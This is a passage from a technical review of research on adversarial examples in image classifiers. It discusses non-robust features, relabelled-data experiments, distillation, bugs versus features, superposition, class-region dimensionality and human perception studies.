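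Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a clearly robust feature, which is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs and which an attacker can change by only 0.1. Before the attack, the average product of the feature and a randomly assigned label (1 or −1) is 0. The attack moves the feature 0.1 towards the assigned label, which raises the average product to 0.1. This correlation is weak but has the correct sign, and thousands of training pictures are enough to detect it. A classifier that learned it would give the feature a positive weight and separate ordinary cats from dogs perfectly. With a fixed permutation, which here means swapping the two labels, the average product is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it. The classifier would learn a negative weight and get every ordinary picture wrong.

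The point holds more generally for a simple linear classifier. Suppose training minimises the simple two-class loss from the previous section, with a limit on the size of the weights. The best weights then point in the direction of m, the average of y·x. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε who wants the label t does best by adding εt·m/‖m‖ to the picture. A second classifier that trains on the perturbed pictures and the labels t gets weights in the direction of

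$$\mathbb{E}[\,t\,x_{adv}\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,t\,x\,] + \varepsilon\,\frac{m}{\lVert m\rVert}$$

If the labels are random, the first term on the right is zero. The second classifier therefore has the same direction as the first, however small ε is and however robust the feature. If the labels are swapped, so that t = −y, the first term is −m and the sum becomes

$$\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert m\rVert} - 1\right) m$$

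This points in the correct direction only if ε is larger than ‖m‖. The classifier's one feature agrees with the label by ‖m‖ on average, and the attacker can lower this agreement by ε, so the feature is non-robust under the same condition. In this simple case, the random-label test succeeds for any predictive feature, but the fixed-permutation test succeeds only for a non-robust one. The distinction is less clear for a deep network, because it combines many features and its training set can contain both robust and non-robust ones.

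Goh measured the leakage in the real training sets. He took ten features from a linear model trained to be robust on CIFAR-10, each a weighted sum of the pixel values, and checked mathematically that they withstood ℓ2 changes of up to 0.25. He then trained a linear classifier using only these ten features. After training on the random-label set, it classified 23.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly, so robust features leak into that set. After training on the fixed-permutation set, it scored 6.81%, which is below chance, as expected if the robust features pointed to the wrong classes.

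The 23.5% figure should be compared with the full network's 63.3%. Goh compares it with 88%, but that matches the result for Restricted ImageNet, and his features come from CIFAR-10. He calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound, since a deep network could extract more from robust features than ten weighted sums can. Ilyas and colleagues' own control suggests a similar amount of leakage. When they attacked an adversarially trained network and assigned random labels, the new network scored 25.2%.

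Engstrom and colleagues accepted the objection and said it was one of the main reasons they had included the fixed permutation. Goh agreed that this version is stronger evidence, and he found it plausible that non-robust features account for most of its accuracy. Because the 63.3% figure mixes two effects in unknown proportions, the case for the claim rests mainly on the lower figures in the table, 43.7% and 33.4%.

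### Five network designs and transfer

Ilyas and colleagues also used five network designs to test their explanation of transfer, that separate networks learn the same fragile patterns.

For each design, they trained a network on the fixed-permutation set, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary pictures. This accuracy shows how readily the design learns the patterns that the ResNet-50 used. They then took a second network of the same design, with standard training on ordinary pictures, and counted how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled it. The designs that learned more from the perturbations were also more vulnerable to these transferred attacks. The relation held even when they counted an attack as successful only if the second network gave the intended target label, so the perturbations were not merely confusing other networks.

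Nakkiran's figures for ordinary PGD attacks fit the same pattern. With the ℓ2 attack, a newly trained network classified 82.5% of adversarial examples as the target class, and a network trained on such examples reached 33.2% accuracy measured against the correct labels. With the ℓ∞ attack, the figures were 52.1% and 23.7%. New networks learned almost nothing about the correct labels from perturbations that Nakkiran designed not to transfer.

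Five designs are a small sample, and a correlation between them doesn't establish the cause. A design that processes pictures in much the same way as a ResNet-50 would do well on both measures, so the correlation might come from how the networks are built as well as from the data. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that some predictive, non-robust features may be learnable only by certain designs, and say they never meant to blame the dataset alone. The experiment still adds to Szegedy and colleagues' early finding that attacks transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. It indicates that what the networks share is at least partly information about the classes.

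### Is it distillation?

In another Distill comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace argued that the experiment is an indirect form of distillation, the long-used technique of training one model on the outputs of another to pass on what the first has learned. A trained network determines which perturbed picture goes with which label, so information about that network leaks into the new training set.

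In his main demonstration, Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% accuracy on test pictures. He used it to label all 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong, with their wrong labels. A new network trained on these alone classified 49.7% of the test pictures correctly, although every training label was wrong and none of the pictures had been adversarially altered.

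In a second demonstration, Wallace trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then used it to label the pictures of clothes in FashionMNIST. The labels were nonsense (one dress became an "8"), but a new network trained only on the clothes with these labels recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

In a third experiment, he scattered 32 points at random over a square, gave each one of two random labels, and trained a small network until it had memorised them all. He then trained a second network only on relabelled adversarial examples of the first. It gave 23 of the 32 points their original labels, where guessing would average 16. Because the labels were random, neither network had a predictive pattern to learn, and the second had learned from the adversarial examples what the first had memorised.

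Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the new network has a different design, so it can't be copying the first network's weights. It must be learning features from the first network, as they had claimed. If the first network's perturbations altered only useless features, the new network would learn those and do badly on ordinary pictures. They explained Wallace's result in the same way. A half-trained network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore label a horse on grass as a "frog". A new network that learns this association will often be right, because many photographs of frogs have green backgrounds. They added that ordinary training could also be called distillation, from the people who labelled the pictures.

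They also doubt that a deep network can be recovered from just any large enough set of its predictions. Other researchers tried and failed to rebuild an 18-layer network from its predictions on random noise. Distillation alone cannot explain why a new network learns to classify from ordinary perturbations but not from the ones Nakkiran designed not to transfer, since both kinds match the attacked network's predictions equally well.

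Wallace mostly explains how the information passes from one network to another, while Ilyas and colleagues explain what it is about. Wallace's examples show that learning from another network's errors is not by itself evidence of imperceptible features, because an error on an unaltered picture can depend on something as visible as a green background. In his training sets the picture determines the label, but in the random-label version Ilyas and colleagues choose the label at random and then use the attack to change the picture to suit it. Anything the new network learns about the classes must therefore come from a change too small for people to notice. Goh's objection still applies to that version, because a small change can carry traces of robust features. The fixed permutation deals with this leakage but brings back visible content, which in that version leads to wrong answers.

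All of these training sets depend on a network that was trained on correct labels. The second network learns to recognize frogs from patterns the first network found in labelled data, so the experiment does not show that anyone could find these patterns without labels.

### Why such small changes are enough

A network can learn from perturbations of length 0.5 because they consistently match the labels, even though a typical CIFAR-10 picture has a length of about 14 after we subtract the average picture. The linear classifier from before shows why consistency matters more than size. Its weights are an average over the training set. With random labels, the contents of the pictures enter that average with random signs and mostly cancel. For a two-class set of 50,000 pictures, what remains has a length of about 14/√50,000, or 0.06. The perturbations always push toward the assigned label, so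 they don't cancel, and their average still has a length of 0.5. The perturbation is 28 times smaller than the picture but contributes eight times as much to what the classifier learns.

The theory is less complete for deep networks, which are not linear. In *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) analysed a network with one hidden layer (a layer of adjustable units between the input and the output). They assumed that the training pictures are mutually orthogonal, meaning that if each picture is written as a list of numbers, multiplying any two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives zero. Under this assumption, they showed that several kinds of perturbation, including changes to only a few pixels, contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalise. The new network's boundary between the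 classes matches that of a network trained on ordinary pictures, except in certain regions. Real photographs are not orthogonal, and two pictures of the same kind of object often have a lot in common.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki dropped that assumption in a second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024). They proved a similar result for any data distribution, provided that the network is wide, meaning that its hidden layer has very many units. A network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples then makes the same predictions as one trained on correctly labelled, unmodified pictures. The researchers also assume that there are two classes with random target labels, that the last layer is fixed, and that training is a continuous process rather than the small steps of gradient descent.

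These theorems explain much of why the random-label version succeeds, but they do not settle whether the features involved are non-robust, because they hold for any data distribution, including one in which every predictive feature is robust. They show how perturbations pass on what a network has learned, which is close to Wallace's point. The fixed-permutation version remains the better evidence on whether the features are non-robust.

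Results for simple data also do not always hold for more complex data. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) examines a task with two normally distributed classes, in which an attacker of any strength perturbs the training points. Even if the attack leaves almost all of these points mislabelled, a classifier trained on them can still reach perfect accuracy on ordinary data, but this does not happen with CIFAR-10.

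### How much of the vulnerability does this explain?

The perturbations in the fixed-permutation set changed the first network's prediction, and a second network learned something from them that was true of ordinary pictures. At least part of what the first network responded to must therefore have been predictive. This counts against explanations that attribute all adversarial examples to accidents of the training sample. According to one such explanation, boundary tilting, a network's boundary between two classes can lie close to the data but extend in directions in which natural pictures hardly vary. A perturbation that crossed such a boundary would not make a dog any more like a frog, so a second network could learn nothing about frogs from it.

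The accuracy figures do not measure how much an ordinary network relies on non-robust features, so dividing 43.7% by 95.3% does not show that such features provide almost half of its accuracy. In the fixed-permutation set, training links the visible content to the wrong labels, which lowers the score. Crawford and colleagues point out that the perturbations may also use too few of the available patterns, and that perturbed training pictures differ from ordinary test pictures. On the other hand, a network that can learn from a non-robust feature when nothing better is available may give it little weight when ears and tails predict the label correctly.

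The experiment also does not show how many adversarial examples work this way. Engstrom and colleagues say they never claimed that all do, and they accept that overfitting and other defects can produce some. They conclude only that removing those defects would not make a network robust as long as it still relied on predictive patterns that a small change can reverse.

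## Do all adversarial examples exploit predictive features of the data?

Some adversarial examples exploit no pattern that predicts the label, and Nakkiran found a way to make them on purpose. An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards the target class, so it tends to add patterns associated with that class. For instance, photographs of planes usually show blue sky, so an attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards "airplane" may make it slightly bluer.

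To keep such patterns out, Nakkiran trained ten extra networks with the same design and data as the network under attack but different random starting parameters. The attack then minimised

$$L(f, x, y_{targ}) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

Here f is the network under attack, the f_i are the ten extra networks, y is the correct label and y_targ is the target label. The first term falls as f's prediction moves towards the target label. The second stays low only if the other ten networks keep predicting the correct label. Making the dog bluer would probably affect all eleven networks and raise the second term, so the attack has to find changes that affect f alone.

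It nearly always found them on CIFAR-10. Nakkiran then tried the results on a new network that was not one of the ten.

| Attack | Gets the target label from the attacked network | Gets the target label from a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% |

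A new network also learns little or nothing about the classes from these examples. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-permutation test with them, new networks scored below 3% under the correct labels and above 70% under the shifted ones, so they had learned only the visible content. Crawford and colleagues repeated the test and got 7.8% under the correct labels. With random labels, they got 11.3%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary perturbations. The random-label result is stronger evidence because even a faint trace of the target class is enough to learn from in that test, yet the new network barely did better than guessing.

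Such examples are adversarial bugs in Crawford and colleagues' sense: each exploits a quirk of one trained model.

### A task with no fragile patterns

Nakkiran also built a task to show how bugs can arise. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and either white (pixels near +1) or black (pixels near −1). Random noise shifts each pixel by up to 0.1, and one label in ten is wrong. A classifier that only checks whether the average pixel is above zero can withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9.

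Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on 10,000 of these pictures until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then reverse its classification of almost every test picture. The network's output has to change steeply over a tiny distance to classify one white picture as "black" and its near-identical neighbours as "white". The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

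This is overfitting. Szegedy and colleagues had rejected overfitting as the whole explanation because separately trained networks make many of the same errors. That objection doesn't apply to bugs, since they don't transfer between networks.

Nakkiran claims that the black-and-white task has no non-robust features "for any reasonable intrinsic definition", but he doesn't accept the definition that Ilyas and colleagues use. He points out that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. For example, the feature "the average pixel is above zero" can be modified to reverse its output whenever any pixel value lies outside the range that the noise allows. No picture in the distribution has such a value, so the two features are equally predictive. But each picture has 3,072 values (three for each of its 1,024 pixels), so at least one is nearly always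 close to the edge of the range, and a tiny change can move it outside and reverse the modified feature's output. Taken literally, the definition implies that every distribution has non-robust features, so the important question is which of these functions networks learn.

### How often do ordinary attacks find bugs?

Crawford and colleagues measured this with what they call an ensemble-based metric. They attacked one ResNet-50 and trained four sister networks, which had the same design, data and training method but different random starts. For each successful attack they averaged the sisters' output probabilities and compared the average for the original picture with the average for the perturbed one:

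$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src})\,\|\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}$$

Here f̃ is the sisters' average output, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. ρ is the average distance between ordinary pictures from the two classes. A score of 1 means the perturbation changed the sisters' output as much as swapping a real dog for a real frog would, while a score near 0 means the perturbation hardly changed it, which suggests a bug.

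Suppose the sisters normally give real dogs a 95% probability of "dog" and 5% of "frog", and the reverse for real frogs. If a perturbation lowers their probability of "dog" from 95% to 90%, the score is about 0.096. A cut-off of 0.10 therefore selects attacks that barely change the sisters' predictions.

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
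|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

With a very small budget, most attacks fail, but most of those that succeed are bugs. Given the network's 94.1% accuracy on unmodified pictures, the attack at 1/255 turned a right answer into a wrong one for roughly 28% of test pictures, and bugs account for about 18% of all test pictures. At 3/255, the attack succeeded on about 90%, and bugs account for about 36%. As the budget grows, the number of bugs therefore rises at first, even though their share of successful attacks falls.

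At 8/255, the usual budget for small colour pictures, PGD finds almost no bugs. They still exist, because every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255. The larger budget lets PGD keep lowering the loss, and it ends up altering patterns that the sisters also respond to. Nakkiran's attack used the same budget on a smaller network and found a non-transferring example for nearly every picture. The percentages therefore reflect which examples PGD tends to find and are weak evidence of how many bugs a network has.

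The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and feature-based examples to lie on a continuous spectrum.

### Sharp dips in the loss

Adversarial examples that exploit bugs are easy to disrupt with ordinary image transformations. Crawford and colleagues took adversarial examples with a budget of 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in the network's training. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, but examples made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time and returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

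To see why, the team moved each picture in two random directions and plotted the loss for the target label. Around a bug, the loss forms a narrow, steep dip, so a small step in almost any direction leads out of it. Around an example that uses predictive features, the loss changes about as gently as it does around an ordinary picture.

If sharpness is the cause, training that avoids sharp surfaces should remove bugs in particular. Sharpness-aware minimisation is such a method. It looks for parameters w whose loss stays low even after the worst small shift e in the parameters themselves:

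$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\lVert e\rVert<\rho} L(w+e, x, y)\Big]$$

(This ρ limits the size of the shift and is unrelated to the ρ in the ensemble score.) After such training, the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8% at a budget of 1/255, and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255.

Sharpness-aware minimisation left the predictive features as fragile as before. To estimate how large a change an attacker needs to alter them, Crawford and colleagues followed the sisters' gradient until the network itself gave the wrong answer. The change had an average ℓ2 length of 0.38 with standard training, 0.38 with sharpness-aware minimisation and 1.61 with adversarial training. A training method can thus remove many bugs without making the predictive features less fragile, which is good evidence that the two are separate weaknesses. Removing bugs also raised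 robust accuracy at 3/255 only from 3.7% to 7.5%.

### Does agreement among sister networks show that a feature is in the data?

The ensemble measure assumes that networks with different random starts learn the same predictive patterns. If only one network in five learns some real predictive pattern, an attack on that pattern will look like a bug. The networks might also agree for a reason unrelated to the labels. For example, natural pictures might hardly vary in some direction, but the design of the network could make every copy respond to it in the same way. An attack in that direction would then fool all five networks and seem to exploit a predictive feature, although the direction predicts nothing.

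Training a new network on the perturbed pictures, as in the relabelled-data experiments, helps with the second problem. But this tests whole training sets, so it can't show that a particular example exploits a predictive feature. It also doesn't explain why networks pick up these patterns and not other predictive ones. Crawford and colleagues accept that their assumption will probably fail for some designs and datasets.

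In an experiment by Li and colleagues, how well attacks transferred between networks depended more on how the networks had learned than on their design. Attacks made against a ResNet-50 trained on labelled pictures transferred well to two networks with quite different designs that had also learned from labels. They transferred poorly to a ResNet-50 trained by contrastive learning, which uses no labels and instead trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture.

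Their main experiment tested whether such methods can learn anything from non-robust features. To build the training set, they changed each picture slightly until the second-to-last layer of a standard network responded to it as it would to some other picture. They then gave the changed picture the other picture's label, so the label had no connection with the visible content. They trained networks on this set without the labels, by contrastive learning, by filling in hidden patches or by removing added noise. They then used the labels to fit a linear classifier to each network's outputs, and divided each classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with ordinary pictures.

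On CIFAR-10, the non-robust set scored 0.433 with contrastive learning and 0.307 with the worst method. A matching set built from a robust network's features never scored below 0.791. Ilyas and colleagues had trained with labels only, and the two kinds of set scored almost the same, 0.823 and 0.854.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and are not truly useful. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to the training pictures of one class so that a network learns to give that label to any picture with the mark.

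The comparison to backdoors is too strong. A backdoor works only on pictures that carry the added mark, whereas non-robust features help classify unaltered test pictures. The low scores also have a simpler explanation. A method without labels learns whatever helps it match, complete or clean up pictures, and that is mostly the visible content, which in this set is unrelated to the label. Such training does little to make the method pick out a faint pattern, however well the pattern predicts the label. Also, for a method that scores 80% with ordinary pictures, 0.307 would mean about 25%, which is above the 10% expected from guessing.

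The results do show that the learner matters. Li and colleagues also extracted fragile patterns from the networks trained without labels, and those didn't carry over to other methods either. A network that learns in another way may not use a fragile pattern, even if the pattern is predictive in the data.

### Parts of visible patterns

Non-robust features may be closer to what people see than the noise-like perturbations suggest. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as a cat's whiskers or the texture of a dog's nose. A small change to the image can disrupt the whiskers while leaving the cat's overall appearance intact. They call this entanglement, and contrast it with patterns that predict the label only because of an accident of the dataset.

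To test it, they trained networks on relabelled adversarial examples, in which only fragile patterns point to the right class. They then tested these networks on pictures that should contain only robust patterns. To make such a picture of a cat, they took a random test picture and changed it until the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network responded as it did to a real photograph of a cat. A network that had learned only accidental patterns, unconnected with anything visible, should do no better than chance on these pictures.

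On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with random labels scored 21% to 23%, which is weak evidence because Goh got 23.5% from leaked robust features alone. The networks trained with the fixed permutation scored 11% to 14%. Leakage can't explain these scores, but they are at most about four points above chance. On nine classes from ImageNet, the fixed-permutation networks scored 22% to 24%. Guessing evenly would give 11%, though the chance level is uncertain if the classes are as unequal as in Restricted ImageNet.

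Further support comes from a failed attempt by Crawford and colleagues to separate the two kinds of feature. Ilyas and colleagues had used a similar method to build a training set meant to contain only robust features, so that standard training could produce a robust network. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on such a set had a robust accuracy of 42.2% at a perturbation size of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network scored 61.6%.

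Li and colleagues had found a similar gap and took it as a sign that vulnerability comes partly from the model, so robust data alone can't remove it. Crawford and colleagues found little sign that the gap consisted of bugs. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255 scored below 0.10, and most of the successful attacks also affected the sister networks. Their explanation is that robust patterns are built from many small fragile ones, so a picture that contains robust patterns also contains fragile ones, and standard training picks these up again. On this view, features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the dataset, and nobody can sort the data into robust and fragile parts in advance.

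### Superposition

Another proposal puts the weakness in the way a network stores its features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), Gorton and Lewis start from the common assumption that a network represents each feature as a direction. If a layer has n units, its activations form a list h of n numbers:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i \vec f_i + \vec b$$

Here f_i is the direction for feature i, a_i is how strongly the feature is active, and b is a constant. At most n directions can be at right angles to one another, so a layer that represents more than n features must have some directions that overlap, which is called superposition. When the directions for features i and j overlap, activating feature i also seems to activate feature j, by a_i times the overlap.

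Such interference does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once, because the network can learn to ignore small activations. But an attacker can slightly activate many features whose interference with one target adds up.

Suppose a layer with 20 units represents 100 features, all equally strong and spread as evenly as possible. If we leave out the step that discards small activations, an attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget can move any one feature √(100/20), or about 2.2, times as far as in a layer without overlap. Most of the gain comes from slightly changing other features, which need not be related to the target class and matter only because this network stores them in overlapping directions.

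Gorton and Lewis tested how superposition affects adversarial vulnerability in small networks, using a set-up that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each network compresses 100 input features into 20 units and is trained to reconstruct them. The network represents more features when each is rarely active, so changing how often they are active changes the amount of superposition. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with superposition, except for one dip where features lay in opposite pairs.

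They then reversed the experiment, using adversarial training to make the networks more robust. These networks packed in fewer features, and the interference in ordinary networks was about twice as large on average.

Gorton and Lewis could run only this second test on real networks, comparing ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet with different degrees of adversarial training. Nobody can count the features in such a network directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks, which they interpret as less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but activations that are simpler for any other reason would also be easier to rebuild.

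In the last group of layers, PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries as clean images. This is consistent with many features interfering at once. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may use more entries for any unusual input. The one-step attack also raised the number by only 2%.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition, because they have no way to change the network's superposition and measure the effect on its robustness.

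### Why does adversarial training reduce superposition?

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests that adversarial training makes a network give up non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack. Elimadi tested this on the same kind of small network, but with 30 input features designated as robust and multiplied by 6.0, and 70 designated as non-robust and multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested. Standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

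The perfect match is less surprising given the feature amplitudes and the attacker's budget. At the highest sparsity, a typical input has about three active strong features, each with a value of about 5.7, and seven active weak ones, each about 0.19, so its length is about 10. The attacker may change it by 10% of the average length, or about 1. This is twice the combined length of the seven weak features, so the attacker could erase all of them at once, but could not erase even one strong feature.

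The network also gains little by keeping the weak features. Leaving out all seven adds about 0.25 to the squared error, while leaving out a single strong feature adds about 32. These settings account for much of the result. Features of intermediate strength would be a harder test, and Elimadi notes that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio between the amplitudes. The task also has no labels, so "non-robust" here means faint, not predictive of a class.

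If the explanation is right, it weakens one of Gorton and Lewis's arguments. They treat the smaller reconstruction error in robust ResNet18s as evidence that superposition contributes to adversarial examples. But a network that discards fragile features will have less superposition whether or not interference made it vulnerable. Only their first experiment supports the causal claim directly. In it, they changed the amount of superposition and vulnerability changed with it, but they could run it only in small networks, and they changed the superposition by changing the data.

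### The region a network calls "cat"

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at the whole set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident. They then measure in how many directions the samples spread, using the participation ratio:

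$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

The λ's are the variances of the samples along their main axes. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real photographs of one class it was about 10. The researchers conclude that the "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, so every picture of a dog lies close to it. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions instead of fixed labels, had regions of similar extent, even for a gibberish caption.

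Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, and random points lay farther from those regions. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. For a few of their classes, the samples began to look like horses or dogs instead of noise.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't be the only cause of adversarial examples. If they were, a robust network would just ignore certain features, but the whole region of inputs it assigns to a class shrinks to far fewer dimensions.

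However, a high dimension partly restates the fact it is meant to explain, which is that small changes are enough to change a standard network's prediction. Random noise needs only a tiny change before a standard network confidently classifies it as a cat. The resulting samples are still almost the same noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A robust network requires a much larger change, which leaves less of the noise.

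The comparison with photographs is also uneven, because it compares everything a network would accept as a cat with only the cat photographs in a dataset, while people also recognise cats in drawings and in noisy or discoloured pictures. The correlation across 18 networks doesn't show that lowering the dimension would make a network robust, since adversarial training may cause both the lower dimension and the robustness.

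### Which accounts compete?

Nakkiran's examples show that some adversarial examples don't alter a predictive pattern, but the relabelled-data experiments show that not all adversarial examples are bugs. Bugs and predictive features can coexist in one network, and the experiments with sharpness-aware minimisation indicate that they do.

Entanglement is also compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account, because it describes what many of the fragile patterns consist of. It conflicts only with the view that these patterns are all accidents of the dataset. The dispute with Li and colleagues is partly about the word "useful", which they reserve for patterns that several learning methods can exploit. Salvatore and colleagues describe the shape of a vulnerable network's class regions, and a network could acquire that shape by responding to thousands of faint predictive patterns.

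Superposition offers a competing explanation of what adversarial perturbations contain. When an attack makes a network classify a picture of a dog as a frog, Ilyas and colleagues expect the perturbation to contain something that is more common in pictures of frogs. Gorton and Lewis expect a mixture of features that are unrelated to frogs but interfere with the network's representation of them. A second network that stores its features differently should learn nothing about frogs from such a mixture, but in the fixed-permutation test, new networks do learn about real frogs from the perturbations.

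Gorton and Lewis answer that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful circuits. For these perturbations to help a new network, roughly the same features would need to overlap in it as in the original. That might happen if the data determine which features can safely share a direction, and the two accounts would then be largely the same.

If each network instead packs its features differently, superposition explains bugs, which don't transfer, better than it explains the examples that do. One could test this by checking whether attacks that don't fool the sister networks cause more interference than attacks that do. Neither Crawford and colleagues nor Gorton and Lewis made that comparison.

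## Why do humans not notice these features, and are the features less real for that?

The definition of a non-robust feature does not refer to people, so whether people overlook such features is a separate question. Researchers have tested it on human viewers.

People might fail to use a pattern because it is too faint to see. They might also see it but ignore it when deciding what a picture shows, or it might slightly influence their decisions without their noticing.

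### Too faint to see

Some adversarial changes are simply too small for people to see. In the panda picture, each value moved by less than one of the 256 levels in a standard 8-bit image file, so such a file can't store the change, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in that picture. A network receives the pixel values directly, while people depend on a screen and their eyes, so we learn little about how people recognise objects when they miss a change this small.

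The eye also loses detail that a camera keeps. Vision is sharpest in roughly the central five degrees of view, and its resolution falls steadily towards the edge. A fine pattern in the corner of a picture may therefore have no effect on someone looking at the middle.

Researchers who allow larger perturbations but need them to be invisible have to test whether people can see them. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of models fitted to human brain scans, used a pilot experiment to confirm that people could not detect noise of the chosen size.

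Limited eyesight is only part of the explanation. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, note that some attacks change the colours of a picture or the pose of an object, which anyone can see. They also cite an experiment that used a version of CIFAR-10 with a single telltale pixel for each class. Networks trained on these pictures learned to classify by the pixel and ignored everything else, whereas people tend to go by an object's shape. In their view, networks often rely on features that people "can see but ignore".

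### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can work out how a network has labelled a strange picture. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 online participants, most of whom had to guess the machine's label. The first experiment used 48 abstract patterns that the network AlexNet had classified as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. When people chose between AlexNet's label and a random one, they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time.

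For the later experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who did better than chance, which was between 81% and 98% across the series. Dujmović and colleagues objected that this measure hides how often people disagreed with the network. With 48 pictures and 48 possible labels, a participant who matched the network twice counted as agreeing with it, and about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing too. They therefore calculated the average agreement.

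| Pictures | Number of labels or pictures to choose from | Average agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, random alternative | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's second choice as the alternative | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, all labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
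| Photographs with an altered corner | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

People match the network's labels more often than chance, but they may be making educated guesses from a colour or a curve. To test this, Dujmović and colleagues chose alternative labels for objects that shared each pattern's obvious features. For example, the network had labelled a pattern with a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", so people could no longer identify the answer from the curve alone. Across ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time on average, close to the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The network had chosen from all 1,000 of its labels with more than 99% confidence.

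Most of these pictures are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because nobody made them by slightly changing a photograph. The digits come closer, and people barely did better than chance on them. Still, the experiments suggest that some of the patterns networks use are visible to people but too unspecific to convince them. Zhou and Firestone compare this to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. A standard classifier can't indicate that difference, because it has to output one of its labels.

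### Small changes that shift people's choices

Elsayed and colleagues tried to make adversarial examples that would fool people. They attacked ten networks at once, after adding to each a layer that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does. They perturbed pictures of cats towards "dog" and dogs towards "cat", and did the same with spiders and snakes, and with broccoli and cabbage. The ℓ∞ budget was 32 levels, four times the usual 8, so the changes were noticeable, but people with unlimited time generally still recognised the object.

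The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then chose between two classes. As a control, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its strength and general appearance but almost entirely removed its effect on networks. Most participants made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with the upside-down one (22 of 35 for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for the vegetables).

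*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of viewers. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in the error rate is 4 to 9 percentage points.

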